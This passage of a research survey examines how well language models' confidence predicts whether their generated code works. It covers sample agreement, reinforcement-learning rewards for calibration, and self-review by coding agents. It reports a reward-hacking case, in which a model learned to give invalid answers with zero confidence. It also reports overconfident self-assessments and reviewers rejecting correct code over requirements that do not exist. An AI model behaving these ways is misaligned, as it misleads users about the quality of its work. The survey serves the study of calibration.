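On Python, agreement beat sequence probability for every model, by 0.10 to 0.25. On Java, the advantage was much smaller, and the lowest token probability did about as well as agreement. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that Java's fixed boilerplate makes the samples less varied. Weighting the classes by token probability didn't help, and for GPT-4o-mini on Python it lowered the AUROC of functional entropy from 0.86 to 0.79.

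Functional entropy also gave fairly useful percentages on Python without any correction. Combining the Brier scores with the pass rates gives skill scores of 0.34 to 0.39 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash-Lite, and 0.19 for Gemini Flash. Gemini Pro solved 91% of the problems, but its skill score was about −0.3, so assuming that every program had a 91% chance of working would have been more accurate. On Java, all five skill scores were between −0.14 and 0.01. A class's share of the samples matches its chance of being correct only if the model is calibrated over behaviours after training, which isn't guaranteed.

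The model that judged equivalence sometimes grouped programs that behaved differently, but it more often separated programs that belonged together. The researchers checked the groupings by running some of the code. In 93–97% of the classes with more than one program, all the programs gave the same results. The SQL check was weaker because it only compared whether each query passed or failed. The judge wrongly separated 10–18% of the Python programs that had matching outputs and up to 45% of the correct SQL queries. These separations make the model that wrote the code look less certain than it is, which is safer than making it look more certain.

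A similar judge worked nearly as well, but using GPT-4o-mini instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.065. Older judges for ordinary language put all of a model's answers into a single class for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, so the resulting entropy was usually close to useless.

### The cost of extra samples

Comparing programs takes several times as much generation as writing one. Valentin and colleagues paid these amounts to run GPT-4o on all 426 MBPP tasks:

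| Programs per task | Faulty tasks detected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Adding a second program gives the largest gain for the extra computation. Running the programs on more inputs helps much less, since going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 takes almost no extra computation and increased the rate from 54% to 81%.

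Using a model to judge whether programs are equivalent adds a little to the cost of generating them. For GPT-4o on Python, Bouchard and colleagues paid about $0.004 for one program, $0.036 for ten more and $0.002 to $0.010 for the comparisons, or about 11 to 13 times the price of a single program in total. Five extra samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most settings, usually within 0.02.

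### When the samples share a mistake

More samples give a more accurate estimate of how often the model produces each behaviour, but they don't change which behaviour is most common. On the task with question marks, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made its most common mistake 23% of the time. Programs with this mistake never moved on to the next letter of the target string in their main loop, so they wrongly reported that some solvable cases had no solution. A vote over enough samples will almost certainly choose this mistake.

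Dai and colleagues drew 30 samples per task from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on recent contest problems. The largest group of programs that behaved the same way was wrong in 52% of model-task combinations. In most of those cases, the model had probably not written any correct program. Among the combinations with at least one correct program, a wrong group was still larger than every correct group 12% of the time.

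Unanimous errors come mostly from mistakes that a model makes almost every time, such as following a familiar pattern that doesn't fit the task. In the leap-year table, the model writes the Gregorian line 25% of the time, so the chance that ten samples all follow the Gregorian rule is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the model wrote that line 95% of the time, the chance would be about 60%.

Using several models can reduce such errors, because a pattern that misleads one may not mislead another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four different models solve the problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. On 147 of the 164 problems, all four programs behaved the same, and 95.2% of these unanimous answers passed. On the other 17 problems, the answer chosen by vote passed 52.9% of the time. Disagreement was a strong warning, but 7 of the 15 failures were unanimous answers.

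Unanimity can be much less reliable on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of unanimous answers to medical questions were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on the hardest one.

Liu also derives a formula for the chance that M models all give the same wrong answer:

floor = s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

In this formula, p is a model's chance of solving a problem, s is the chance that a wrong answer is the one popular mistake, and E is the average over problems. Suppose four models always solve the same half of the problems, and each has a 20% chance of solving each of the others. If s is 0.5, all four make the same mistake on 1.3% of problems. If s is 0.9, they do so on 13%. How similar the models' mistakes are can therefore matter as much as how often they make them.

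### How independent are different models?

Engineers were trying a related idea with human programmers long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of a missile-defence program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

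In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the shared specification.

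Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. For over two thirds of all possible groups of three, the vote never failed. But these programs had already passed 200 tests, so most of their remaining mistakes affected only rare inputs. Voting is less likely to help when a model misinterprets the whole task.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 contest-style problems. They used 12 models, five programming languages and three ways of writing the prompt. A program counted as reliable only if it passed every test. A vote among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the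 same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so asking a different model for a function helps more than asking the same model for it in another language.

### Changing the question

Dai and colleagues tried to keep a model from making matching mistakes by having it also solve a different but related problem. For example, if the original task is to convert data into text, the related one may be to recover the data from the text. If both programs are correct, each should undo the other's work. The two tasks usually need different algorithms, so a mistake in one program is less likely to have an exact counterpart in the other.

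The task with question marks has several valid answers, so it needs a more complicated version. The model writes one program that lists every valid way to fill in the string, and another that works backwards from a filled-in string to the targets that could have produced it. If the two match, the first program is used to check the original solutions. This check rejected the common mistake with probability 0.23 and accepted the correct solution with probability 0.07.

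Across the three models, a match of this kind raised the chance that a program was correct by about 16 percentage points more than the best alternative check, such as a specification written by the same model. Simply translating the task into Chinese and solving it again helped little, apparently because the model made the same mistakes in both languages.

On recent LiveCodeBench problems, programs accepted by the new method were correct about 7 percentage points more often than programs accepted by a rule that requires at least half the samples to behave the same way. The new method took around 2.5 times as long as ordinary voting and used 4.9 times as many tokens.

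The method can still accept wrong code. In 17% of its failures, the related program repeated the original mistake, often because the model had solved the reverse problem by calling its own solution to the forward one. In another 51%, the model couldn't solve the related problem, so the method often rejected correct code.

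## How does post-training change what the probability means?

Most models that programmers use have had post-training after their initial training on existing text. Post-training often starts with instruction tuning, where the model still learns to predict the next token, but in good answers to requests. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of the preferred ones. For code, developers can also run tests and reward the model for programs that pass.

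A base model's probability for a program estimates how often that program would follow the prompt in code like the training data. Reward training shifts probability towards outputs that earned reward. A program rare in public code can become likely because it passed the tests, and a coding style can become likely because raters preferred it.

### One update with a pass or fail reward

Training of this kind often includes a penalty for moving far from the old model. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

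new P(y | x) = old P(y | x) × e^(r/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward for program y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the reward is the program's log-probability, the result is the power distribution that power sampling is designed to draw from.

Suppose r is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, and β = 0.5. Every passing program's probability is then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. In this invented example, the model sometimes solves the first problem but never the second.

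| Program | Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, A | pass | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Problem 1, B | pass | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Problem 1, C | fail | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Problem 1, D | fail | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Problem 2, E | fail | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Problem 2, F | fail | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On the first problem, the chance of a working program rises from 40% to 83%, and a second update of the same size would raise it to 97%. Greedy decoding now produces A instead of C. On the second problem nothing changes, because all the programs earn the same reward. The failing program E still has a higher probability than the working program A, so a user who compares programs across the two problems by probability would trust E over A.

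GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the same limitation. The model writes a group of programs for each problem, and GRPO scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight programs pass, each passing program gets +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77. If all eight fail, they all get zero, so the problem provides no direct signal about either the code or the confidence.

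A real network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on solved problems also changes its behaviour on unsolved ones. If it learns to strongly favour one approach, it may also favour that approach on problems where it is wrong. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that a correctness reward gives wrong answers the same score whether they all agree or all differ. A model can therefore learn to repeat one mistake, which makes checking whether samples agree a less reliable way to detect errors.

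Without a term that encourages variety, any mixture of correct programs earns the same perfect reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore make too strong a claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that the best solution in this case puts all the probability on a single correct text. But probability does seem to concentrate in practice. Tomihari and Sato cite work in which models trained on verifiable rewards did better than their earlier versions when given few samples per problem, but sometimes did worse when given many.

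### Measured effects on confidence

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model that was already post-trained, on maths problems. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but it solved only about 42% of the problems after training. Across five maths benchmarks, the AUROC of confidence based on token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.75, but its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.25 because the model got more answers right.

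The results on code were better. After training on coding problems, the model's accuracy on one version of LiveCodeBench rose from 22.8% to 32.0%, its ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.39, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Its confidence was still far too high, but it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones somewhat better.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger improvement with the same model and algorithm. Averaged over four coding test sets, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 58.1%, the ECE of the model's written confidence figures fell from 0.42 to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The ECE fell by more than accuracy rose, so higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The ECE also varied considerably between training runs.

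Yu and colleagues trained three models on question answering with a plain correctness reward. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, each model's average ECE changed by less than 0.02. So rewarding correct results does not reliably worsen calibration further in models that have already had post-training, but it doesn't make their confidence accurate either. Such experiments can't show how much calibration the models lost in earlier post-training.

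### Why a base model might be calibrated over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for the calibration that post-training can reduce. They group a model's sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. Programs can be grouped by behaviour in a similar way.

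Suppose this confidence is 70% on a set of questions, but the largest group is right on only 60% of them. Then there is a simple way to lower the loss: whenever the largest group has a total probability of 0.7, scale down all the texts in it until the total is 0.6, and scale up the others. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

before the change and

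−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

after it. The loss falls by about 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that training on next-token prediction finds any reduction in loss that is easy for the network to learn. If it does, a well-trained base model should already have made this one. The assumption is more plausible because developers monitor the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it starts to rise.

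But the adjustment has to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely as an answer, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. This requires an estimate of how likely the answer is to be Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can compute this estimate at each point in the answer, the adjustment takes only a small addition to the network. They therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one.

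### Tests on questions and maths

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Even models with under a billion parameters were calibrated, although they got fewer answers right.

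Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To separate the effects of the training stages, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and an instruction-tuned version were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), was much less well calibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning still uses the next-token loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models, and other preference training may have a different effect.

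Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, even base models. A model often can't predict its final answer before it reasons, so the condition fails. The base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder maths.

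The researchers also tested the condition directly. They trained a small add-on for base models of five sizes to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's final answers. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was usually well calibrated.

### Does the condition hold for programs?

None of these tests involved code. For a short completion, such as one line of a familiar function, a base model can plausibly estimate in advance which behaviour it will write. A long program is more like a maths problem with many steps. If it requires 20 decisions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the program works about 36% of the time. To estimate that before writing, the model would have to anticipate all 20 decisions, including mistakes such as a wrong loop limit. The condition therefore seems unlikely to hold for long programs.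 The add-on experiment could test this, since it needs no correct solutions.

Calibration over behaviours might not be enough even where the condition holds. Next-token training also teaches the model to reproduce bugs as often as they appear in the training text, so a behaviour's calibrated probability matches its chance of being correct only if the code in that text is correct.

The theory also assumes that questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer is wrong. It could fail in the same way on a request for a leap-year rule in a computer game's invented calendar.

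### Code written after reasoning

Reasoning changes what a user can learn from the probabilities even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Let x be the request, z the reasoning and y the final code. The model's overall probability for the code is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The token probabilities of the final code give only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the model actually wrote.

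Suppose a task requires the Julian leap-year rule. The model's reasoning arrives at the Julian rule 70% of the time and the Gregorian rule 30%. Either way, it writes the matching line with probability 0.98. The user sees 0.98 for both the right line and the wrong one, because the model made the uncertain choice earlier. Some choices, such as variable names or a detail that the reasoning didn't settle, can stay open until the model writes the code, so the probabilities still carry some information.

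If the score includes the reasoning tokens, as in the geometric mean Campos and colleagues used, it reflects the earlier choice. But it also reflects every choice of wording in the reasoning, and a long explanation can contain hundreds of those. A more direct way to estimate the 70/30 split is to have the model reason from the start several times and compare how the resulting programs behave.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

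Since a pass or fail reward doesn't depend on confidence, researchers have tried adding a reward that does. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes RLCR, in which the model writes a confidence q after its answer. With a = 1 for a correct answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model's average reward is 0.36 when it states a confidence of 0.6, and only 0.20 when it states 1. In general, if an answer has chance p of being correct and the model states a confidence equal to p, its average reward is p², so the model still gains by improving its answers.

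According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the squared penalty works because it can never exceed 1, while a logarithmic penalty has no limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns about −0.19 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a toy prediction task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. It had an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%, compared with an ECE of 0.02 and an accuracy of 34.4% for the squared version.

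Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for both goals still makes them interfere. In an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence as well, while better calibration requires lower confidence. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the answer and a separate reward to the confidence figure. The target for that figure combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of right answers in its group. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+:

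| Training | LiveCodeBench accuracy | ECE | AUROC | HumanEval+ accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.8% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 90.2% | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| GRPO, tests only | 32.0% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 94.4% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| RLCR | 26.7% | 0.23 | 0.79 | 93.1% | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| DCPO | 31.4% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 94.7% | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Both methods made confidence much more useful, and DCPO did so with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the DCPO model's ECE on LiveCodeBench is 0.22, which is still too large for users to take its percentages literally.

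Fan and colleagues compared the same two methods on code. RLCR was better calibrated than DCPO, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.15, but was again less accurate. Calibration also transferred poorly between subjects. When they trained the models on maths and tested them on code, the ECE rose to 0.23 for RLCR and 0.33 for DCPO.

The confidence figures also clustered on a few values. On code, DCPO gave its highest confidence to about half the answers, so no cutoff could separate the better answers within that half. Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail without retraining. They averaged all the numbers the model could have written, weighting each by its probability, instead of using only the one it wrote. If a model has a 60% chance of writing 0.9 and a 40% chance of writing 0.5, this average is 0.74. On code, averaging raised DCPO's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 and plain GRPO's from 0.75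 to 0.83.

The paper's own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes the confidence from their probabilities instead of using a written number. The confidence is H's share of the combined probability, so if H has a probability of 0.06 and L 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. Because this share is a smooth function of the network's weights, training can adjust it directly, as it adjusts token probabilities in next-token prediction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on code when each model answers only the problems on which it is most confident.

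| Training | Most confident 50% | Most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57.2 | 47.8 |
| GRPO, tests only | 79.7 | 65.2 |
| RLCR | 80.9 | 60.8 |
| DCPO | 86.3 | 67.9 |
| CREDO | 88.5 | 68.6 |

CREDO's lead over DCPO is small, and at 80% it is within the variation between training runs. These figures also combine better confidence with better code, so they don't measure calibration alone.

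Yu and colleagues train agreement between samples instead of a separate confidence figure. They give correct answers extra reward for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers extra reward for disagreeing with them. Suppose three of eight programs work and behave the same, four share a mistake and one has a different mistake. Each working program agrees with two of the other seven, so its extra reward is 2/7, or 0.29. Each program with the shared mistake disagrees with four of the other seven, so its extra reward is 4/7, or 0.57. The program with the different mistake disagrees with all seven, so its extra reward is 1.

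Used alone, this extra reward would favour unusual wrong programs over correct ones. Yu and colleagues therefore add it to the ordinary correctness reward, with a weight that starts low and increases during training. Across four sets of factual questions, the three models' average ECEs fell from 0.17–0.26 to 0.11–0.13, and AUROC rose by 0.06–0.09. Yu and colleagues did not report results on code, where such training could help models like Claude 4 Opus, whose ten programs usually shared the same mistake.

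### Which models still reveal token probabilities

Anyone can compute token probabilities for an open-weight model by running it, but access to them in the main commercial models is now more limited. OpenAI provides them only when reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but it ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google used to provide them, and its *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows developers how to get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, and was told that the omission is intentional for all 3.x models.

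Users of these models therefore can't compute a sequence probability or an exact average of the confidence figures a model might have written. They can approximate that average by asking for a confidence figure several times and averaging the answers, but this takes more compute.

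## Can a model judge its own code by reading it again?

Comparing many programs takes a lot of compute and misses mistakes that they all share. Showing the model its finished code and asking whether it is correct takes less compute. The model can then consider the whole program at once, whereas it wrote the early lines before the later ones existed.

### True or false

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The only options are "True" and "False", so probability isn't split among many wordings, as it is when a model writes a program.

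The researchers tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on HumanEval and on sets of trivia, arithmetic, story-completion and maths questions. On HumanEval, programs with a P(True) above 0.5 passed substantially more often than the model's programs overall, and the difference grew with model size. When the prompt contained no solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated because it stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers. Adding 20 examples generally improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of answers.

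A model was better at judging one of its answers to a short question when it first saw several of them, but this made less difference on HumanEval. It is much harder to tell that two differently written programs behave the same than that two short answers are both "Thomas Jefferson".

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would solve a problem. For Python functions from GitHub, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.69 when this training used only trivia, and 0.88 when it included other Python functions. So a model can learn to predict fairly well which problems it usually solves, but these predictions don't identify which of its programs for a given problem is right.

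In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83 on Python. This result could also come partly from the model recognizing hard problems rather than incorrect code.

### Wrong programs that look right

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs for each problem. Three families of open models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, wrote the programs at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from HumanEval, the interview-practice site LeetCode, and ODEX, a set of tasks that use many Python libraries.

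The researchers then threw out the most obvious failures. A wrong HumanEval program had to pass at least 10% of the tests to stay in the set. A wrong LeetCode program had to finish without crashing or taking too long, and an ODEX program only had to be short and valid Python. They call the remaining wrong programs counterfeits, although a human could still easily see that many of them are wrong. Each problem contributed five counterfeits and five correct programs, so guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

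CodeLlama-34B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and GPT-3.5 classified about 60% of the HumanEval and ODEX programs correctly, even after reasoning step by step. They did much better on correct programs than on plausible but incorrect ones, because they tended to classify any program as correct. GPT-4 classified about 80% correctly and didn't have this bias.

One counterfeit was supposed to check that every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket. It only compared the number of opening and closing brackets, so it would accept `><`. GPT-3.5 judged it correct, on the grounds that equal numbers meant every opening bracket had a partner. But when GPT-3.5 was asked to write the function itself, its answer accounted for the fact that the closing bracket has to come later.

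GPT-4 missed a subtler mistake. The task involved numbers whose square can be cut into pieces that add up to the number, such as 9, because 9² is 81 and 8 + 1 = 9. The program stopped as soon as the pieces reached the right total, even if there were digits left over. It would accept 37, whose square is 1369, because 1 + 36 = 37, ignoring the final 9. In another case, GPT-4 noticed that a program ignored capital consonants but approved it on the assumption that capitals wouldn't occur, although the program failed one of the task's own examples.

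Gu and colleagues also removed the task descriptions and asked the models to predict what a program would output for a given input. The models did much worse on inputs where a counterfeit gives a wrong output. On these inputs, the models other than GPT-4 often predicted the output of a correct program, sometimes more often than the counterfeit's actual output.

GPT-4 still made this mistake, but less often. One function for checking brackets began by returning `False` if the text contained `)` anywhere, so it returned `False` for `()`. GPT-4 said that this line had no effect because the `)` came after a `(`. A correct bracket checker would take that order into account, but this line doesn't.

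In a third test, models had to repair a counterfeit after being told only that it was wrong. A fair test compares repair with writing a new program from scratch, since either could replace the wrong one. Repair did best with DeepSeek-Coder-33B on HumanEval, where it beat a new attempt on 35 of 81 problems. In the other settings, repair did worse than a new attempt on a large majority of problems.

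Models were also no better at judging programs for problems they could usually solve than for other problems. A high pass rate on a type of task is therefore weak evidence that the model will detect its own failed attempts.

### Patches from coding agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on much larger pieces of code. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance that each patch was correct. It could read and search the repository but not run code.

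For comparison, another agent made its estimate from the task and the repository before any patch existed. A third saw the patch, like the ordinary reviewer, but had instructions to look for bugs before estimating. The table shows each method's average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Patches that passed | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
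| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The ordinary reviewers were far too confident and barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. They gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of success. For all three models, the agents that hadn't seen a patch had a slightly higher AUROC.

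One failed patch was meant to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave it 82%.

The differences in AUROC could be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.67 with the patch and from 0.49 to 0.78 without it. Each model produced only 22 to 35 successful patches, so reading the patch may still help somewhat, though the results make a large benefit unlikely for GPT and Claude.

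These AUROCs are well below those for P(True) on short Python problems. One likely reason is that a patch can fail because of code elsewhere in the repository, which the reviewer has to find first. The models also wrote their estimates as numbers, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

Letting a model watch an agent at work didn't help much either. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to estimate the agent's chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded, so falling confidence was a poor reason to stop an agent early.

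Models can also overrate how well their code follows explicit instructions, such as a ban on a certain library. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) compared models' own assessments with automatic checks and found the assessments consistently too favourable. Some models stated a rule correctly in their plan and then broke it in the code.

### Asking for bugs

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, telling the models to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review with this instruction took almost twice as many steps as an ordinary one and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

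One patch for the website Open Library was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results, but it failed. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the rest of the code and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function, which builds the output, still left the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

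A lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found more real bugs. When only about a quarter of patches work and the average estimate is 70%, subtracting the same amount from every estimate also lowers ECE. This is roughly what happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by an average of 11 percentage points for passing patches and 12 for failing ones.

Claude's estimates fell by 0.08 for passing patches and 0.16 for failing ones, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18. The instructions also seem to have improved both models' ranking of the patches, although neither improvement was statistically significant.

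Platt scaling brought the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews down to 0.01, much lower than bug hunting did. But their AUROC was only 0.58, so the scaled estimates were probably all close to GPT's pass rate of 35%, which would be another case of bucket collapse.

Even the bug-hunting estimates were worse than always predicting the base rate. Their Brier scores correspond to skill scores of about −0.36 for GPT, −1.97 for Gemini and −0.32 for Claude.

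### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer that looks hard for faults can also find faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 task descriptions, each with one correct and one buggy program. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a fix as well if the answer was no. These are some of the error rates on HumanEval:

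| Model and prompt | Buggy programs approved | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 0.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with explanation and fix | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% |

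Asking for more than a verdict often made the models stricter. When the prompt also asked for a fix, GPT-4o rejected 73.2% of the correct HumanEval programs and 87.9% of the correct MBPP programs. Asking for an explanation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on HumanEval from about 86% to 71%, because the additional correct programs it rejected far outnumbered the additional incorrect ones it caught. But explanations slightly lowered Gemini's rate of false rejections on HumanEval.

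About 48% of the 4,190 false rejections that Jin and Chen analysed were based on a supposed logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some rejections may have been reasonable. Gu and colleagues note that HumanEval descriptions are often vague, and a program can pass the tests while following only one possible interpretation.

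These models were too strict, while most of those Gu and colleagues tested were too lenient. The two studies used different prompts and models, and also different kinds of wrong programs. Jin and Chen used known or deliberately inserted bugs, while Gu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made themselves and that had passed a first filter. The mistakes Gu and colleagues used are closer to those a model has to find in its own code.

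False rejections matter most when the code is usually right. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 90 work, and a reviewer has the error rates shown in the table for Claude with the simplest prompt. The reviewer rejects about 24 working programs and 10 broken ones, so fewer than a third of the rejected programs are broken. Nearly all of the 66 approved programs work, but this result depends on the reviewer catching 98% of the model's real mistakes, which the results on counterfeits make doubtful.

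*DevBench* (2026) compared a model's scores for code with human ratings and describes 50 disagreements. The model's score was too high in 31 of them and too low in 19. In 12 of the 31, the model had rewarded extra code that the task didn't need. In 6 of the 19, it had marked down correct code for an unusual style, such as a compact expression instead of a loop.

### A model's own code and other models' code

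Gu and colleagues had models judge their own and one another's programs, and found no sign that a model was worse at judging its own. A model could be worse at this because the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the review. The result doesn't cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which judged only code from the open models.

Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were always easier to judge, even for larger models. A small model's wrong answers are often obviously wrong, so this finding doesn't show that authorship matters. Gu and colleagues found that, with the obvious failures removed, programs from weaker and stronger models were about equally hard to judge.

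Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini on 25 patches from each model. Both models rated GPT's patches higher on average. GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

Part of GPT's preference may have been justified. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right. On the full set of 100 tasks, 35% of GPT's patches and 22% of Gemini's passed. If those rates also held for the 25 patches, GPT overrated its own by 39 percentage points and Gemini's by 29, while Gemini overrated its own by 50 points and GPT's by 56. Both models greatly overrated both sets of patches, and the difference between their ratings of their own and the other's was comparatively small.

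*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures bias in a similar way, by comparing a judge's verdicts with test results. A judge with zero bias can still be wrong about every program. This happens, for example, if five of ten programs work and the judge approves only the other five.

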